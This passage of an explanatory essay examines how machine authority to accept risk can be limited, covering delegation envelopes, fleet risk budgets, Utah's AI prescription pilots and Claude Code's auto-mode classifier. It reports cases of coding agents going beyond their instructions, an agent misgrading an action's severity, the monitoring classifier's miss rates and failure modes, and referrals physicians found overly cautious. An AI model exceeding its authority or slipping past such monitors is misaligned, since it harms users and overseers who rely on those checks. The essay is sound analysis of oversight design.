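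Weak checks are better at revealing a persistent fault than at stopping a particular action. Suppose a reviewer examines a random 20 of the plant's 400 actions each day and recognises half of the dangerous ones in that sample. The reviewer has about a 10 percent chance of finding a dangerous action on any given day, and about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one over 20 days. The discovery could come too late for anyone already hurt, but the owners would learn that the controller needed fixing.

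The case against nominal oversight is therefore strongest when the human check replaces something better, such as more testing, or when the law allows the machine to operate only because a person signs off. If the check is an addition, and the owners are open about how few errors it catches, it is hard to see why having no check would be better.

Green's solution is to make institutions prove that their oversight works. A government agency would have to justify in writing its use of an algorithm, provide evidence that any human reviewers improve the decisions, and obtain public approval before using it. Under the same rule, the chemical plant's owners would have to disclose that their operator stops only one dangerous action in four. The neighbours could then object before the controller started operating.

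## How can a machine's authority to accept risk be limited?

An operator who can't properly review 400 actions a day can still help decide, before the controller starts, which actions the controller may take alone. The owners can limit the kinds of action a machine takes, the total risk it runs, and how long its authority lasts. They can also decide whether it may go ahead or only stop. Some AI agents that run software commands or renew prescriptions already work under limits like these, so there is some evidence about how well the limits hold.

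### The delegation envelope

A delegation envelope is the explicit set of actions a machine may take without asking a person. *Toward a Science of Intent* defines the envelope to include an action only if the request is clear, the evidence is acceptable, the method is allowed, and the machine is authorised to act. The machine must ask before taking an action at the edge of the envelope, and must either refer an action outside it to someone or not take it.

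Suppose a shop employee tells a software agent to "delete the old customer records" from the live database behind the shop's website. "Old" could mean the records of every customer who joined before 2019, or only of those who have bought nothing since then, and the first reading would delete the records of some of the shop's most loyal customers. The agent also needs the current policy on how long to keep records. It should make a backup and try the command on a copy of the data first. The employee may also have permission to read the records but not to delete them. A more capable agent might write a better deletion command, but that would not give the employee permission to delete the records.

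An agent will seldom be certain that all four conditions hold, so a stricter version of the envelope sets a minimum probability that they do, which is higher for more severe actions. If the agent is 98 percent sure of the meaning, 97 percent sure of the evidence, 99 percent sure of the method and 98 percent sure of its authority, and these judgments are independent, the chance that all four conditions hold is about 92 percent. The shop might require 90 percent for archiving records, which anyone could reverse, and 99.9 percent for deleting them permanently. The agent could then archive the records at once but would have to ask before deleting them.

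This works only if the percentages are reliable, and a model's stated confidence often isn't. Rewording a request without changing its meaning can also move it into or out of the envelope. *Toward a Science of Intent* proposes ways to measure such failures but reports no trial. It also acknowledges that a harmful policy can authorise harmful actions. An envelope can show that the shop permitted a deletion, but the deletion may still be unfair to the customers.

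Actions that are acceptable one at a time may be unacceptable together. An employee might have permission to draft payments and to approve them, but not to do both for the same payment. An agent allowed to delete up to 1,000 records at a time without asking could empty a database of a million records in a thousand deletions. The agent's authority therefore needs limits on whole sequences of actions, including their total risk.

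### A budget for the whole fleet

A risk budget caps the total risk that machines may accept across all their decisions. Suppose a company has 1,000 autonomous ships, each sailing 5,000 hours a year, and each ship's controller accepts a 2 in a million chance of collision every hour to stay on schedule. Each acceptance looks negligible, and each ship should average only one collision in a hundred years. But the fleet sails 5 million hours a year, so the company should expect about ten collisions annually.

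Now suppose a regulator caps the fleet at four expected collisions a year. Slowing down cuts the chance of a collision to 0.5 in a million per hour, so if every ship always went slowly, the expected number would be 2.5 a year. The cap allows another 1.5, which is how many would be added by sailing 1 million of those hours at full speed. The ships may therefore sail at full speed a fifth of the time.

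The company would want to use those hours where delay costs most. Suppose delay costs more than £300 an hour in exactly a fifth of the hours. As in the earlier fog example, slowing down is worth £30 an hour in safety, so with a disproportion factor of 3, a ship could keep its speed when delay costs £100 an hour. Under the cap it would slow down, although the danger to its own crew is the same. The cap in effect raises the disproportion factor from 3 to 10, so whoever sets the cap sets part of the risk criterion.

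A fleet-wide total also makes it easier to check the controllers' estimates. The chance of eight or more collisions in a year is only about 5 percent if the estimates are right, but about 91 percent if the true risk is three times as high. The company would then probably discover the error within a year, though only after many people had been hurt.

Until then, the budget would be misleading, because it counts estimated risk. A controller that underestimates the danger of fog will also deduct too little from its budget. The company must also decide what happens when a ship runs out of full-speed hours in October and then has an injured sailor aboard. It could keep some hours in reserve, or let someone ashore grant more. If five companies in the same strait are each capped at four expected collisions a year, people using the strait could still face up to twenty.

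### Permission to stop but not to go ahead

Another limit is to let a machine refuse or stop, but let only a person accept more risk. For example, a plant's safety system can shut down a reactor but can't authorise anyone to run it above the pressure limit. *Toward a Science of Intent* gives a simple proof that making the four conditions stricter never adds an action to the envelope. A machine that may only tighten its own limits therefore can't give itself new powers, although it may restrict itself until it is useless.

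This arrangement assumes that stopping is safe, but stopping a chemical plant or a ship is often unsafe. It also fails when stopping deprives a person of something they need. If an insurer's software denies coverage for an operation, the patient may suffer more from the denial than from the operation.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, reverses the usual limit by restricting software's power to refuse rather than its power to approve. Only a physician or another qualified professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, but the law doesn't stop an insurer's software from approving care. This makes sense because the patient's doctor has normally already judged the treatment worthwhile. A mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a mistaken refusal could harm the patient's health.

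When software prescribes drugs itself, a wrong approval could give someone a harmful drug, and a wrong refusal could leave them without their blood pressure tablets. Neither approving nor refusing is always safe, so a better limit is to let the software approve within narrow bounds and make it pass everything else to a doctor.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing this approach. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a state rule for one company's product if the agency that regulates the field agrees. In the first medical pilot, which began in January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions.

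The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lets the system renew drugs on a fixed list for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not start or change a treatment. The list contains no controlled substances. The system must refer a case to a physician if it finds conflicting information or signs of a complication, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

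Utah went further in October 2026 with a pilot in which a system from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The system chooses only from preapproved treatments. It offers creams and gels but no oral drugs, and excludes severe acne. Both pilots reduce human review in stages.

| Stage | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla Health: first acne prescriptions |
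|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves each renewal until a group of drugs reaches 250 | A physician approves each prescription, for 100 patients |
| 2 | The AI acts alone and physicians review every decision afterwards, for 1,000 patients | The AI acts alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily, for 500 patients |
| 3 | Physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month | Physicians review a sample each week |

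According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company that misses a benchmark cannot advance to the next stage. The office also requires more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. This requirement resembles the version of the delegation envelope in which required confidence rises with severity.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97 percent of the time. Physicians thought 31 percent of the AI's clinical referrals were overly cautious.

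At these rates, the system would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests, including about 22 that neither physician would find appropriate on the information available. Up to 87 of the other 280 requests would go to a doctor unnecessarily. The 22 renewals are more worrying for the second stage, when they would go straight to a pharmacist. But the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent review.

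Seven months after the launch, physicians were still approving every renewal, so these results show only what the AI would have done alone. An earlier status note, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. At that point, the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later stages.

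### Ending the authority

Doctronic's permission lasted 12 months. The office or the company could end it at any time and for any reason, after which the ordinary licensing rules would apply again. The company had to log every decision point, report monthly on approvals, refusals and complaints, and tell the office about any harm it learned of. The first term ended in October 2026. The office says that continuing the pilot requires a new decision, but it is unclear whether the office has made one.

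Expiry is valuable because the machine loses its authority if nobody looks at the evidence, whereas an open-ended permission would continue. Ending a pilot in Utah is fairly easy because patients can go back to their doctors. Withdrawing a controller's authority at a chemical plant could be much harder if the operators no longer knew how to run the plant without it.

Logs and later reviews work best when a person is responsible for acting on them. Utah requires a physician's name on every prescription, but in the second stage that physician may not have seen the case before the patient gets the drug. Under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not discipline Doctronic's physicians merely for being the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, but the name offers less assurance than it would on an ordinary prescription.

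Utah may also have lacked the power to grant all of this authority. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. A decision not to enforce a rule is weaker than permission, since the regulator could reverse it. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system might need federal approval as a medical device.

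### Who approves a coding agent's commands?

Coding agents, which write programs, run commands and sometimes change live systems, raise the same problem, and they can make a mistake in seconds. In its published constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to weigh an action's benefits against the probability, severity and reversibility of its harms, and prohibits a few actions whatever the benefit. The weighing has no numerical thresholds, so the model has to judge each case. A separate system of permissions limits what the model can do if it judges badly.

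Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, used to ask the user before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a newer mode in which a classifier, a second AI model, makes most of those decisions. The agent can read files freely and edit files within its project, because users can review and reverse those edits. Most other actions go to the classifier, which blocks those that look destructive, send data outside or go beyond what the user asked for. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

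The classifier's rules treat vague requests cautiously. An instruction to "clean up" some files, for example, doesn't authorise deleting them all, so the shop's agent would probably have to ask before emptying its database.

The classifier blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. In terms of the four conditions, this was an error about the agent's authority.

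Human approval did much worse in a later experiment, which Anthropic cited when it made auto mode the default for many users in August. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual approval requests. They stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, while the classifier stopped 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 requests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. But real users approve 97 percent of approval requests, which suggests that many of them aren't checking carefully either.

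BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with a much less favourable result. In scenarios that varied how much damage an action could do, auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, a miss rate of 81 percent. The test used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model. Part of the difference seems to come from actions that never reach the classifier, since the miss rate was about 70 percent among the actions it was supposed to check.

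An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the cases it was measured on. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Permanently deleting customer records would be such a change, whatever the classifier decided.

### Who grades the severity?

An envelope that requires more confidence for severe actions depends on someone grading severity correctly. If the shop's agent did its own grading, it could treat a permanent deletion as routine tidying and apply the 90 percent threshold instead of the 99.9 percent one. Even without intending to deceive, an agent that mistook the live database for a test copy would make the same error with high confidence.

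In auto mode, a separate classifier decides whether to approve the agent's commands. It sees those commands and the user's messages but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve one. This offers some protection, although the two models may still miss the same risks.

Models also help produce the evidence that such systems are safe. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions its safety systems had flagged, from 0 for a fully reversible local change to 10 for irreversible damage to a whole company. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The difference could partly reflect the kinds of work people do in each mode. If the grader underrates the same harms as the classifier, the comparison will also make auto mode look safer than it is.

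People can reduce this problem by fixing some grades in advance. Utah excludes controlled substances whatever the AI concludes about a patient, and auto mode has "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside destination, which the classifier is designed never to approve. But a list can't capture everything that makes an action severe. Uploading code to the company's private store is routine, while uploading it to a public one may be a serious leak. A sensible compromise is for people to set a minimum grade for each kind of action and let the machine raise the grade but not lower it below that minimum. The shop could put every permanent deletion in the top grade, and the agent could add other actions to that grade when it noticed something unusual.

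### Limits that widen step by step

Even good limits may be loosened over time. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, advise giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires, but expect growing economic pressure to grant more. A small increase is easy to approve because the last one caused no visible trouble. If the shop raised its agent's deletion limit by 10 percent every three months, the limit would rise from 1,000 records to more than 3,100 in three years without anyone proposing so large an increase.

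Claude Code's users have widened limits in this way. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of its command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Each rule saved its author some interruptions, and probably few people checked what their rules allowed in total. Auto mode now ignores the broadest rules while it runs.

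Utah's AI pilots moved from renewals to first prescriptions within nine months. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that all three pilots the state added in October could eventually operate without human review. These are separate agreements, and the state has also tightened limits, removing two drugs from Doctronic's list and requiring 250 reviewed prescriptions for each group of drugs instead of 250 overall. But the original agreement allowed one 12-month extension, and Utah's AI office now says it may grant two. Zach Boyd, the office's director, said its parent department "draws and redraws those lines all the time", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*.

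A limit can also change in practice while its written terms stay the same. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found many of its referrals too cautious. The drug list and the stages of review would not change. Tuning would spare some patients a wait, but it could also let through more renewals that no physician would approve.

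Someone outside the company therefore needs to compare the machine's current authority with what people originally approved, not just with last month's version. The state's medical board was poorly placed to do this at first. In April 2026 it complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out in reply that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The board now has a working group that discusses new proposals with the office.

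Publishing the terms also lets other people check them. Under Doctronic's agreement, physicians must review every decision for the first 1,000 patients in the second stage. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will review only 10 percent of them. The office's list of changes to the agreement doesn't include this reduction, so either the article is wrong or the review requirement was cut without a public explanation.
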